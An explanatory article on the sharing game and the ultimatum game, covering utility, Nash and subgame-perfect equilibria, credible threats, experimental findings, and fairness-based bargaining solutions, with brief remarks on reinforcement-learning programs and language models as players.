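# The sharing game and the ultimatum game: fairness, rejection and credible threats among people and AI agents

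## The rules of the game and what it represents

The sharing game and the ultimatum game are two versions of one bargaining problem from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide something, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. The division stands if the responder accepts, but both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. Economists and psychologists have used the game since the late 1970s to study bargaining and fairness, and researchers now also put AI systems in either role.

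The sharing game is a textbook version of the ultimatum game, described in Shoham and Leyton-Brown's *Multiagent Systems* (2009). A brother and sister have two identical presents from their parents, neither of which can be divided. The brother proposes that he keep both (2–0), that each keep one (1–1), or that his sister keep both (0–2). She then accepts or rejects his proposal.

The game can be drawn as a tree. The brother moves first, choosing one of three branches, one for each proposal: 2–0, 1–1 or 0–2. At the end of each branch, the sister chooses between two more, "yes" and "no". Each of the six end points shows a pair of payoffs, the brother's first. "No" leads to (0, 0) after any proposal, while "yes" leads to (2, 0) after 2–0, (1, 1) after 1–1 and (0, 2) after 0–2.

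The brother and the sister are the players. A move is a player's choice at a point in the tree, and the numbers at the end points are the payoffs.

### Payoffs and utility

The payoffs in the game tree are utilities, numbers that represent how much each player values an outcome. In this game they equal the number of presents each sibling receives, because Shoham and Leyton-Brown explicitly assume that both siblings value the two presents equally and additively, so that a second present is worth as much as the first.

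John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard method for assigning utilities in 1944. The outcome a player likes best has utility 1, and the one she likes least has utility 0. An outcome in between has utility *p* if she is indifferent between it and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst one otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such utilities exist if the player's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, including that she can rank any two outcomes and that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. She then acts as if to maximize expected utility.

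For the sister, the best outcome is two presents, with a utility of 1, and the worst is none, with a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between one present for certain and a coin toss for both or neither, one present has a utility of ½. Multiplying all her utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change her preferences, so 0, ½ and 1 can be doubled to give the 0, 1 and 2 in the tree. If the presents are two copies of the same book, the second is of little use to her, and she might need a 90% chance of getting both to give up a certain one. One present then has a utility of 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the payoffs in the tree are different even though the number of presents and the rules are the same.

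An amount of money is not the same as its utility to a player. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare a sure payment of $999,999 with an even chance of two million dollars or nothing. The gamble pays one dollar more on average, but most people would take the sure payment. If these figures were utilities, a player would choose the gamble, because its expected utility is higher and utilities already account for the player's attitude to risk.

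Utility also need not be selfish. Van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014), in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, point out that the axioms behind utility apply to whole outcomes, including what the other player gets. A sister who minds her brother getting both presents can have a utility below zero for saying "yes" to 2–0. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that everybody in the economy is after money to keep their main problem simple, and van Damme and colleagues hold them partly to blame for the habit of reading payoffs as cash. The habit is hard to avoid because experimenters can hand out money but not utility. But turning down money breaks a rule of rational choice only if the player cares about nothing else.

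### Three strategies and eight

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that names a move for every point of the game at which the player might have to act. The brother has one such point and three moves there, so he has three strategies. The sister has three such points, one for each proposed division (2–0, 1–1 and 0–2), and two moves at each, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies.

The table lists all eight, with the payoffs that each produces against each proposal (the brother's payoff first).

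| Sister's answers to 2–0, 1–1, 0–2 | Brother proposes 2–0 | Brother proposes 1–1 | Brother proposes 0–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| yes, yes, no | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| yes, no, yes | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| yes, no, no | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| no, yes, yes | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| no, yes, no | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| no, no, yes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| no, no, no | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

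The table has 24 cells where the tree has only six end points, because the sister answers only one proposal and her other two answers make no difference to the result. It may seem wasteful to write those answers down at all. The reason for doing so is that the brother's best proposal depends on them. Suppose he believes that his sister's plan is "no, yes, yes". Proposing 2–0 would then bring him nothing, 1–1 would bring him one present, and 0–2 nothing again. He proposes 1–1, she says yes, and her refusal of 2–0 never comes up, although it decided the outcome. (Whether he ought to believe in that refusal is a separate matter, and most of the theory of the game is about it.)

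The game depends on the sister seeing the proposal before she answers. If she had to answer without seeing it, she would have two strategies instead of eight, and she could not treat a mean proposal differently from a generous one. Experimenters have also tested this variant, called the Yes-No game.

Some of the eight plans look odd. With "yes, no, yes", the sister accepts a proposal that gives her nothing, refuses one present and accepts two. The more natural plans have a rejection threshold, which is the smallest offer (her part of the total) that she will accept. The threshold is zero for "yes, yes, yes", one present for "no, yes, yes" and two for "no, no, yes". With "no, no, no", she refuses everything. In the other four plans, she accepts some offer and refuses a larger one. People do occasionally behave like that, mostly by refusing offers of more than half.

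### The same game with money

In the ultimatum game, two players divide a sum of money. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) gives the rules as follows. The proposer splits a sum *p* into a part *x* to keep and a part *y* to offer, neither of them negative, with *x* + *y* = *p*. The responder sees the split and chooses δ, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The proposer then receives δ*x* and the responder δ*y*. The sum is fixed, so the players waste money only if they fail to agree.

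If the players divide $10 in whole dollars, the proposer has eleven possible offers, from $0 to $10. A strategy for the responder specifies whether to accept or reject each offer, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 strategies. Only eleven of these accept every offer at or above some threshold and reject all lower offers, and one more rejects everything. Experimenters often ask responders for the smallest offer they would accept, which is much quicker than asking about every offer but requires assuming that anyone who would accept $3 would also accept $4.

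The money version also differs from the sharing game in the offers it allows. With two indivisible presents, the smallest offer above zero is half of the total, and the sister loses nothing by refusing 2–0 because she gets nothing either way. When the total is $10, an offer can be unequal and still worth something, so a responder gives up money by refusing $1. Most of the research is about offers like this.

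The name "ultimatum game" goes back at least to Harsanyi's *On the rationality postulates underlying the theory of cooperative games* (1961). He used it for bargaining in which one side can bind itself in advance, under a heavy penalty, to insist on a certain demand. He concluded that this side would rationally make the largest demand the rules allow. Güth and Kocher begin their account with a theoretical paper that Werner Güth wrote in 1976 while looking for games with fair and efficient outcomes.

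The first ultimatum game experiment came about partly by chance. In September 1977, Güth's first month as a professor in Cologne, two colleagues held a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists and offered money to anyone who would run an experiment. Güth received 1,000 German marks and began to prepare. Van Damme and colleagues date the sessions to autumn 1979, and Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the results in 1982 as *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. The stakes were small. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, list 21 first-round cases with no more than 10 marks to divide. Many proposers offered far more than the minimum, and some responders turned money down. Researchers have since run thousands of experiments.

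Earlier bargaining experiments usually had people sit face to face and talk freely. Güth wanted to avoid this because two people who can see and hear each other may settle on equal shares because they like each other, already know each other, or find one another trustworthy. He chose the simplest bargaining rule he could think of and meant to add complications later. Van Damme and colleagues find the resulting game trivial as conventional game theory but very rich as psychology. Kocher recalls the psychologist Amnon Rapoport going further and calling it one of the most complex games in experimental economics. Each of the two players has only one move, but it is hard to explain why a given responder refused.

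### A used car, and what the rules leave out

The game models how two parties divide a gain that they can only make together. This situation is more common than the one in the game itself, where a stranger gives two people $10 on condition that they agree how to split it.

Suppose only one person in town is selling a used car and only one person wants to buy one. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The sale creates a total gain of $3,000, and the price determines how it is divided. At $6,500, each side gains $1,500. If the buyer offers $5,300 and convincingly refuses to go higher, the seller can accept and gain $300, leaving the buyer $2,700, or refuse and gain nothing. The seller's $300 is 10% of the total gain, the same share as $1 out of $10.

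If the seller refuses, he still has a car worth $5,000, and the buyer still has the money. "Nothing" in the game therefore means no gain over a player's outside option, which is what the player has if no agreement is reached. The players divide only the value above their outside options. If a second buyer made a firm bid of $6,000, the seller's outside option would rise by $1,000, and only $2,000 would be left to divide with the first buyer. This is why the example needs a town with one seller and one buyer. In experiments where two or more proposers compete for a single responder, the responder gets nearly the whole sum. The game fits better where nobody else can step in, as when a union that can shut down a company negotiates with its management.

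Even in that town, real haggling has features that the game's rules exclude. The seller could answer $5,300 with $7,000, but the ultimatum game allows no counter-offers, and a rejection ends the game. The seller might also refuse to build a reputation for holding out, which could get a better price from the next buyer, or from the same buyer next year. The standard experiment rules this out by having two strangers play once, often without learning who the other is. The buyer could also plead poverty, promise a favour or threaten to walk away, whereas players of the basic game exchange only one proposal and one answer.

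The laboratory version makes two more simplifications. Both players know how much there is to divide, while a car buyer rarely knows the seller's lowest price. And neither player has earned the money, so neither has a better claim to it. A result from the basic game may not carry over to a negotiation where any of these conditions is different, and much of the later research changes them one at a time.

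### Who can play

A player can be a person or any other system that can make a proposal or answer yes or no. Researchers have used two kinds of computer program as players, which work quite differently.

One kind of program learns its strategy from reward instead of having a designer write it. The program plays many times, receives a number after each round, and shifts towards moves that have brought higher numbers. A simple version in the sister's role keeps six estimates, one for each answer to each proposal, all starting at zero. It usually gives the answer with the higher estimate, but occasionally answers at random to try the alternative. After each round it moves the estimate for the answer it gave, say, a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. The first time it accepts 1–1 and receives 1, that estimate rises from 0 to 0.1. The next time it rises to 0.19, and it keeps rising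 towards 1, while the estimate for refusing 1–1 stays at zero. After 2–0 both answers bring nothing, so the program never learns to prefer either. The designer decides what counts as reward, which can be the number of presents, or that number minus a penalty when the shares are unequal. With the penalty, the program may learn to refuse offers that it would otherwise learn to accept.

A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to give useful answers to people's requests. It can play the game without practising first. The researcher describes the rules in ordinary words, tells the model its role and the offer, and treats its reply as a move. The $10 is usually imaginary, and nobody pays the model. Researchers can also ask for its answer to every possible offer,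 each in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers don't affect later ones, and combine the answers into a complete strategy like the sister's.

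## When a threat to reject is credible

The sister's plan to refuse 2–0 can get her a present without her having to refuse anything. She might try for more by telling her brother she will say no unless he gives her both presents. If he believes her, he expects to get nothing whatever he proposes, so he may as well let her have both. But if he proposes 1–1 anyway, she has to choose between one present and none, so she has a good reason to accept it despite her threat.

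A threat is credible if the player who makes it would have no reason to back down when the time came to carry it out. The sister's demand for both presents is consistent with Nash equilibrium but not with subgame perfection, a stricter standard that rules out threats that aren't credible.

### Nine Nash equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Write B(*b*, *s*) for the brother's payoff and S(*b*, *s*) for the sister's when he makes proposal *b* and she follows plan *s*. The pair (*b*, *s*) is a Nash equilibrium if

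- B(*b*, *s*) ≥ B(*b*′, *s*) for every other proposal *b*′, and
- S(*b*, *s*) ≥ S(*b*, *s*′) for every other plan *s*′.

Ties matter a great deal in this game. The signs are ≥ rather than > because a player who would do equally well with another strategy has no reason to switch.

Nine of the 24 pairs are Nash equilibria in pure strategies, which leave nothing to chance. If the brother proposes 2–0, the sister gets nothing under any plan, so she can't gain by changing hers. He can gain by changing his offer only if she would refuse 2–0 and accept 1–1, which is true of two of her eight plans. Each of the other six plans forms an equilibrium with 2–0.

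If the brother proposes 1–1 and neither sibling can gain by changing only their own plan, the sister must accept 1–1, since she would otherwise gain by accepting it, and she must refuse 2–0, since her brother would otherwise propose it. Her plan is therefore either "no, yes, yes" or "no, yes, no". If he proposes 0–2 under the same condition, she must accept it and refuse the other two proposals, since he would otherwise get something by making one of them, so only "no, no, yes" fits.

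| Brother proposes | Sister's answers to 2–0, 1–1, 0–2 | Payoffs | Offers she would refuse at a loss to herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | yes, yes, yes | 2, 0 | none |
| 2–0 | yes, yes, no | 2, 0 | two presents |
| 2–0 | yes, no, yes | 2, 0 | one present |
| 2–0 | yes, no, no | 2, 0 | one or two presents |
| 2–0 | no, no, yes | 0, 0 | one present |
| 2–0 | no, no, no | 0, 0 | one or two presents |
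| 1–1 | no, yes, yes | 1, 1 | none |
| 1–1 | no, yes, no | 1, 1 | two presents |
| 0–2 | no, no, yes | 0, 2 | one present |

In two of these equilibria the brother proposes 2–0, his sister refuses, and both get nothing. These outcomes qualify because Nash equilibrium requires only that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. She gets nothing from 2–0 whether she accepts or refuses, and he gets nothing from any other proposal because she would refuse 1–1 as well.

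The last row shows the sister demanding both presents. She loses nothing by planning to refuse 1–1 as long as her brother never proposes it, so she has no reason to change the plan. If he did propose it, she would lose a present by refusing.

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, explains the same flaw with an incumbent firm and a challenger that may enter its market. If the challenger enters, the incumbent either fights or gives way. The payoffs, with the challenger's first, are (1, 2) if the challenger stays out, (2, 1) if it enters and the incumbent gives way, and (0, 0) if it enters and the incumbent fights. In one Nash equilibrium, the incumbent plans to fight and the challenger stays out. But if the challenger did enter, the incumbent would get 0 by fighting and 1 by giving way.

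Osborne also asks how the challenger could know that the incumbent would fight. He treats a Nash equilibrium as a steady state, a pattern that lasts because the players have learned from long experience what to expect of each other. A brother who always proposes 0–2 never gets that experience, because he never sees how his sister answers 1–1. If he occasionally proposes 1–1, by mistake or as an experiment, he will find that she accepts.

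### Working backward

A subgame is the part of a game that remains after some sequence of moves. The sharing game has four subgames: the whole game, and the sister's choice after each of the three proposals. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. It is also a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, because the whole game is one of its own subgames.

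We find these equilibria by backward induction, working out the best moves at the end of the tree, taking them as given, and then working out the best move one step earlier. After 2–0, the sister gets nothing either way, so both answers are best. After 1–1 or 0–2, she says yes because she gets one or two presents instead of none. That leaves "yes, yes, yes" and "no, yes, yes" as her possible strategies.

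If the sister accepts everything, the brother's best proposal is 2–0. If she refuses only 2–0, his best proposal is 1–1. These are the two pure subgame-perfect equilibria, shown in the table rows with "none" in the last column. Four of the other seven Nash equilibria lead to the same divisions as these two and differ only in the sister's answers to proposals the brother doesn't make. The remaining three, with payoffs of (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 2), have outcomes that neither pure subgame-perfect equilibrium produces.

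### Why refusing 2–0 is credible

The sister can credibly threaten to refuse 2–0 because she gets nothing whether she accepts or refuses. If her brother proposes it, she has no reason either to abandon the threat or to carry it out, so he can't use backward induction to predict which of the two equilibria will occur.

She could also accept 2–0 with some probability *p* and always accept the other two proposals. Then 2–0 is worth 2*p* to her brother on average, and 1–1 is worth 1. He proposes 2–0 if *p* is above ½ and 1–1 if it is below ½, and at exactly ½ he doesn't mind which. Every value of *p* therefore belongs to some subgame-perfect equilibrium. If *p* is 0.8, he proposes 2–0, and she rejects it one time in five, leaving both with nothing. Rejection can happen in this game even if both players are fully rational and know each other's strategies.

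When the brother can't calculate how his sister will respond, he could still learn what to expect from experience. Osborne considers a version of the market game in which the incumbent doesn't care whether it fights, so both outcomes are subgame-perfect. A challenger who had met hundreds of incumbents, all of whom gave way, could reasonably expect the next one to give way too. Similarly, a brother in a town where sisters always refuse 2–0 would be wise to propose 1–1.

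A small reward is enough to break the sister's tie between accepting and refusing 2–0. Suppose the children's grandmother gives her a sweet, worth much less to her than a present, whenever the two fail to agree. She then strictly prefers to refuse 2–0, and 1–1 is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. If she gets the sweet for saying yes instead, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is 2–0.

### Ten dollars and a divisible sum

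In *Subgame Perfect Application*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham solve the ultimatum game for $10 split in whole dollars. A responder who cares only about her own money accepts every offer from $1 to $10. If she is offered $0, she gets nothing either way, so she may accept, reject or choose at random. The proposer offers $0 or $1, depending on how he expects her to respond to $0. If she accepts $0 with probability *p*, he expects to get 10*p* dollars by offering nothing and $9 by offering $1, so he offers nothing if *p* is above 0.9.

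The responder can therefore gain only the smallest unit into which the players can divide the total by refusing an offer of nothing. In the sharing game, that unit is half of the total. If the players divide the $10 into whole dollars, it is a tenth, and if they can divide it into cents, it is one cent. The proposer will keep that last cent only if he is more than 99.9% sure that she would accept an offer of nothing. The sharing game's equal division results from there being just two presents and has nothing to do with fairness.

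If the players can divide the sum as finely as they like, the responder isn't guaranteed even a cent. Suppose she accepts every offer except zero. Osborne shows that the proposer then has no best offer. For any positive offer *x*, *x*/2 is better for him because she accepts that too, and an offer of zero gets him nothing. Her plan can't be part of an equilibrium, because each player in an equilibrium must be making a best move. The same is true if she refuses zero only some of the time, because a small enough positive offer is still better for him than zero. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, he offers nothing and she accepts every offer, including zero.

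Every split can occur in a Nash equilibrium, although subgame perfection allows only the very lowest offers. Suppose the responder accepts $7 or more and refuses anything less. The proposer's best offer is then $7, which leaves him $3. The responder can't gain by changing her plan, because accepting lower offers makes no difference when he offers $7. The same argument works for any other amount, including the whole $10.

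### When refusal pays something

In the basic game, a responder who rejects gets nothing. Suppose instead that the players divide 100 and that a rejection gives the responder 40 and the proposer nothing. A responder who cares only about her own payoff now refuses any offer below 40 and accepts any offer above it. At 40 she is indifferent, as the sister in the sharing game is after a 2–0 proposal. If the sum can be divided into any amounts, she accepts 40 in equilibrium, so the proposer offers 40 and keeps 60. If it can only be divided into whole units, he offers 40 or 41, depending on whether she would accept 40.

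Her threshold is 40 because she gets 40 by refusing, and it rises by one for every unit added to her outside option. Her threat to refuse 30 is much more credible than the sister's threat to refuse 2–0, because she gains 10 by carrying it out. Her threat also has nothing to do with fairness. A researcher who sees someone turn down 35 out of 100 can't tell whether the person objected to the division without knowing what they got by refusing.

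In an exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibrium*, a student named Alice negotiates her wage with Google while holding an offer from Yahoo. In the last round, she accepts any wage that at least matches Yahoo's, so Google offers exactly Yahoo's wage. Her value to Google doesn't affect the offer, as long as it is more than Yahoo's wage.

The proposer may also have an outside option, which can prevent a deal but doesn't change the responder's threshold. If a rejection paid the proposer 70 and the responder 40, he would not offer her the 40 she needs to accept, because he would keep only 60. Together they would get 110 if she rejected, which is more than the 100 they have to split.

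### What the prediction assumes

The prediction that a proposer offers next to nothing depends on Osborne's assumption that each person cares only about the amount of money she receives. A responder with inequality aversion loses utility when shares differ, so the smallest offer she will accept is higher, and backward induction then leads to a larger offer.

Another assumption is that the responder can't commit to an answer before she sees the offer. If she could bind herself to refuse anything below $9, the proposer would do best to offer $9.

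How an experimenter collects the answers can affect whether a threat to reject is credible. The MIT notes warn that subgame perfection can be very sensitive to how one models a situation. Suppose the sister must hand in her answers to all three possible proposals before she sees her brother's, and he doesn't see her answers. She then makes no choice after seeing an offer, so the only subgame is the whole game. All nine Nash equilibria are therefore subgame-perfect, including the one in which she gets both presents.

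She still has a reason not to write "no, no, yes". If her brother proposes 1–1, she gets one present fewer than with "no, yes, yes". After any other proposal, both plans give her the same number. So "no, yes, yes" is the better choice unless she is certain that he will not propose 1–1.

The players must also know something about each other's rationality. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, Aumann (1995) proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games where players see all earlier moves. Common knowledge means that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

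A two-move game needs much less. Balkenborg and Winter (1997) show in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* that it is enough if the first player is rational and knows that the second player is too. The sister doesn't need to know anything about her brother's reasoning, because she sees his proposal before she answers.

Their proof covers only games in which no player gets the same payoff at two end points, and the sharing game doesn't meet that condition. The reasoning still works for 1–1 and 0–2, where the sister has one best answer. It fails after 2–0, because her brother can know that she is rational and still not know what she will say.

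### Objections to backward induction

Some game theorists doubt that rational players would always follow backward induction. Binmore argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that a player who departs from it gives the others evidence that he is irrational, which they would be foolish to ignore when they plan their replies. A theory of rational play therefore has to cover what happens after an irrational move.

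His example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. In the MIT notes' version, the first player, here called Ann, can stop at once for payoffs of (1, 1), with hers listed first. If she continues, the second player, Bob, can stop for (0, 4). If he continues too, Ann can stop for (3, 3) or continue for (2, 5).

Backward induction starts at Ann's last turn, where she would stop because 3 is more than 2. Expecting this, Bob would stop on the turn before, because 4 is more than 3, so Ann should stop at once and take 1. If she continues instead, Bob has seen her depart from backward induction, and he may wonder whether she will follow it at her last turn. If he thinks it more likely than not that she will continue again, he should continue too. Ann then gets at least 2, so continuing may have been better for her than stopping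 at once and taking 1.

This objection does little to weaken the prediction for the ultimatum game, because the proposer doesn't move again after making his offer. An odd offer may be evidence that he is irrational, but the responder doesn't need to predict his behavior, and her payoff from each answer doesn't depend on what she thinks of him. Balkenborg and Winter's condition fits this case, since it requires knowledge only about players who move later.

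Binmore also faults Aumann for defining rationality without considering what would happen if a player left the predicted path. Halpern's *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (2016) traces a similar dispute between Aumann and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to their different interpretations of the statement that a player would act rationally if a certain point in the game were reached. Each man's result is correct under his own interpretation. Binmore later argued in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably redefined.

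The more serious objection is that people don't play this game as the theory predicts. In the first experiment, in Cologne, a proposer following the theory would have demanded everything, or all but a hundredth of a mark. Osborne reports that proposers demanded 65% of the sum on average, and 69% when the experimenters repeated the session a week later. Responders rejected almost 20% of offers, and one turned down 3 marks out of 7.

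Some people reject low offers even when the total is more than a week's wage, so small stakes don't fully explain these rejections. Jackson and colleagues summarize a 1998 experiment in which Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth had people in Slovakia divide 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, at a time when the average monthly wage was 5,500. The average offer was between 42% and 46% of the total at all three stakes. Responders rejected 10 of 21 offers below a quarter of the total when 300 crowns were at stake, and 12 of 32 when 1,500 were. Higher stakes may have made people more willing to accept a poor offer.

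Another reply is that proposers may be reasoning correctly about responders who, unlike those in the theory, sometimes refuse low offers. Suppose a proposer with $10 is sure that the responder would accept $4, which would leave him $6. Offering $1 would leave him $9 if she accepted, so it is worth doing only if the chance that she accepts is above two-thirds. A selfish proposer who thinks the chance is lower should offer $4 instead. Generous offers are therefore weak evidence against backward induction, and it is the refusals that need explaining.

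Jackson and colleagues suggest that the model's payoffs may be wrong, because people value equity or act on emotion. But this alone doesn't explain why rejections happen so often, because a proposer who knew the responder's minimum would offer it. Osborne argues that responders differ in how much they care about equity and that proposers don't know how much their own responder cares, so some offer too little.

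## What a fair split means when the players' utilities differ

A responder who cares about equity needs some notion of what counts as an equal division. In the sharing game so far, both siblings value the presents alike, so 1–1 is equal by any measure. If they value the presents differently, giving each sibling one present can still leave one much better off than the other.

### A sister who values presents more

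Suppose each present is worth 3 to the sister and still 1 to her brother. If she accepts, the payoffs are (2, 0) for 2–0, (1, 3) for 1–1 and (0, 6) for 0–2. If she refuses, both still get nothing.

Changing the scale of the sister's payoffs leaves the game with the same nine Nash equilibria in pure strategies, and the same two are subgame-perfect. She compares only her own payoffs with one another, and she prefers 3 to 0 just as she preferred 1 to 0. Her brother's payoffs haven't changed, so his best proposal against each of her plans is the same too.

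But an equal split can now mean equal numbers of presents or equal utilities. A 1–1 split gives the brother a utility of 1 and the sister a utility of 3. For their utilities to be equal, she must get fewer presents than he does. If they could cut the presents up, he would get one and a half and she would get half of one, for a utility of 1.5 each. Since they can't, they could toss a coin to decide whether he gets both presents or they get one each, which gives each of them an expected utility of 1.5. It may seem odd that the child who cares more about presents should get fewer of them. Someone who wanted the greatest total utility would give her both, for a total of 6.

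A refusal also gives the siblings equal utilities, because both get zero, so a sensible standard of fairness has to rule out waste. Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal if no other possible outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. All three divisions here are Pareto-optimal, but a refusal isn't.

### A brother with no use for a second present

Now suppose each present is worth 1 to the sister again, but the presents are two copies of the same book, so her brother has no use for the second. His utility is 1 whether he gets one copy or two. The payoffs are (1, 0) for 2–0, (1, 1) for 1–1 and (0, 2) for 0–2.

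This is more than a change of scale, because the brother used to be indifferent between one present for certain and a coin toss for both or neither, and now he prefers the certain present.

If the sister accepts 2–0 with probability *p*, proposing it is worth *p* to her brother, and proposing 1–1 is worth 1. He should therefore propose 1–1 if there is any chance that she would refuse 2–0, whereas in the original game he would do so only if that chance was at least a half. The number of pure Nash equilibria rises from nine to eleven, because 1–1 is now also a best proposal against the two plans in which she would accept both 2–0 and 1–1. One of the two new equilibria is subgame-perfect. The old equilibrium in which he proposes 2–0 and she accepts everything survives, but only because he gains nothing by switching to 1–1. It is also wasteful, since 1–1 would give her a present without making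 him worse off.

The siblings could still disagree about whether 1–1 is fair. It gives them equal numbers of books and, on this scale, equal utility, but the sister might object that her brother gets everything he could want from the presents while she gets only half of what she could want.

### Why the game can't compare utilities

The sister's choices cannot show that a present is worth three times as much to her as to her brother. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures each player's utility only from choices among lotteries over that player's own outcomes, so we can choose each player's scale separately. Tripling the sister's payoffs leaves the preferences and predicted behaviour unchanged, but it changes which division counts as making the siblings equally well off.

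Comparing one person's utility with another's (interpersonal comparison of utility) requires an assumption from outside the game. One of several possible assumptions is that everyone's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. The drawback is that a child who barely cares about presents then counts as much as one who has longed for them all year.

Another option is to measure each child's gain in money. Suppose the sister would pay $30 for each present and her brother would pay $10. If they can pay each other, she could take both presents, worth $60 to her, and give him $30. Each then gains $30, and no other arrangement produces a larger total gain in dollars. Calling this split fair assumes that a dollar means as much to one child as to the other. The brother may have offered only $10 because that was all he had.

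A parent might judge that the sister would enjoy the presents more. People often make such judgements and may well be right, but the parent is relying on knowledge of the children that isn't in the game tree.

A theory that only predicts how selfish players bargain may not need to compare their utilities. If the sister comes to want presents three times as much, her threat to refuse a 2–0 split is as credible as before, and her brother has no new reason to give way. How much she wants presents does matter for judging what she ought to get.

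### Four solutions and $100

Bargaining theorists have proposed several rules for choosing among agreements that benefit both sides. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) sets out four of them. Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the players' utilities from an agreement, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities if they fail to agree. The players' gains are therefore *u*₁ − *d*₁ and *u*₂ − *d*₂.

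- The Nash solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto-optimal agreement that gives both players the same fraction of the largest gain each could have had.
- The equal-utility solution, also called egalitarian, is the Pareto-optimal agreement that makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. In the $100 example below, this makes the gains equal.
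- The greatest-total-utility solution, also called utilitarian, is the agreement with the largest sum, *u*₁ + *u*₂.

Suppose the players divide $100 and both get nothing if they disagree. The proposer's utility is the number of dollars he keeps. The responder's is the square root of the number she receives, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. She would be indifferent between $25 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing, because $25 gives her a utility of 5, half the 10 she would get from $100.

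If she receives *y* dollars, the utilities are 100 − *y* for him and √*y* for her. The Nash solution maximizes (100 − *y*)√*y*. Setting the derivative to zero gives 100 − *y* = 2*y*, so she receives $33.33. The largest possible gains are 100 for him and 10 for her, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires (100 − *y*)/100 = √*y*/10. She then receives $38.20, and each player gets about 61.8% of the largest possible gain. Equal utility requires 100 − *y* = √*y*, which gives her $90.49. Total utility, 100 − *y* + √*y*, is largest when she receives $0.25.

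The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the responder's utility multiplied by ten, which is the effect of taking the square root of her money in cents instead of dollars.

| Rule | Responder gets | Proposer keeps | Responder's utility | Responder gets if her utility is 10√*y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal utility | $90.49 | $9.51 | 9.51 | $38.20 |
| Equal money | $50.00 | $50.00 | 7.07 | $50.00 |
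| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $38.20 | $61.80 | 6.18 | $38.20 |
| Nash | $33.33 | $66.67 | 5.77 | $33.33 |
| Greatest total utility | $0.25 | $99.75 | 0.50 | $25.00 |
| Subgame-perfect play | about $0 | about $100 | about 0 | about $0 |

Subgame-perfect play gives her almost nothing on either scale, because she prefers any positive amount to none. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on her scale either. At the Nash solution, one more dollar for her would raise her utility by about 1.5% and lower his by about 1.5%, and these percentages are the same in any unit. The equal-utility and greatest-total solutions do depend on her scale. Switching it from dollars to cents moves the equal-utility offer from $90.49 to $38.20. Anyone who defends either rule has to justify the choice of scale.

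It is harder to say whether the Nash solution is fair. It gives the responder less than half only because extra dollars matter less and less to her. That may well be true of a poor responder if the first $20 would pay for something she badly needs. The Nash solution would then give her less than the $50 it gives a rich responder who values every dollar equally. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives the poor responder less, but the gap is smaller.

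### What separates Nash from Kalai–Smorodinsky

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions share three axioms, which are conditions a theorist requires of any acceptable solution. First, the agreement must be Pareto-optimal. Second, swapping the players' labels must not affect the result, a condition Stastny and colleagues call impartiality. Third, changing the units or the zero point of either player's utility must not change the agreement.

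The Nash solution also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that it stays the same if some of the other possible agreements are ruled out. Suppose a new rule forbids offers above $50 in the example. The Nash solution is still $33.33. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the responder's largest possible utility falls from 10 to about 7.07, and her payment falls from $38.20 to $26.79. Whether this is a fault depends on how one thinks of bargaining. If a player can give up an extreme demand in return for a concession, losing that demand should weaken her position.

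In place of that axiom, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies monotonicity. Suppose two business partners, Carol and Dan, can choose between utilities of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), with Carol's first, or any lottery over these. Both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give them 75 each. Then (100, 70) becomes available. For any utility Carol gets, Dan can now get at least as much as before, and the most Carol can get is still 100. Monotonicity requires that Dan not end up worse off. The Nash solution moves to (100, 70), where the product of their utilities is 7,000 rather than 5,625, so Dan loses 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a lottery that gives each of them about 76.9.

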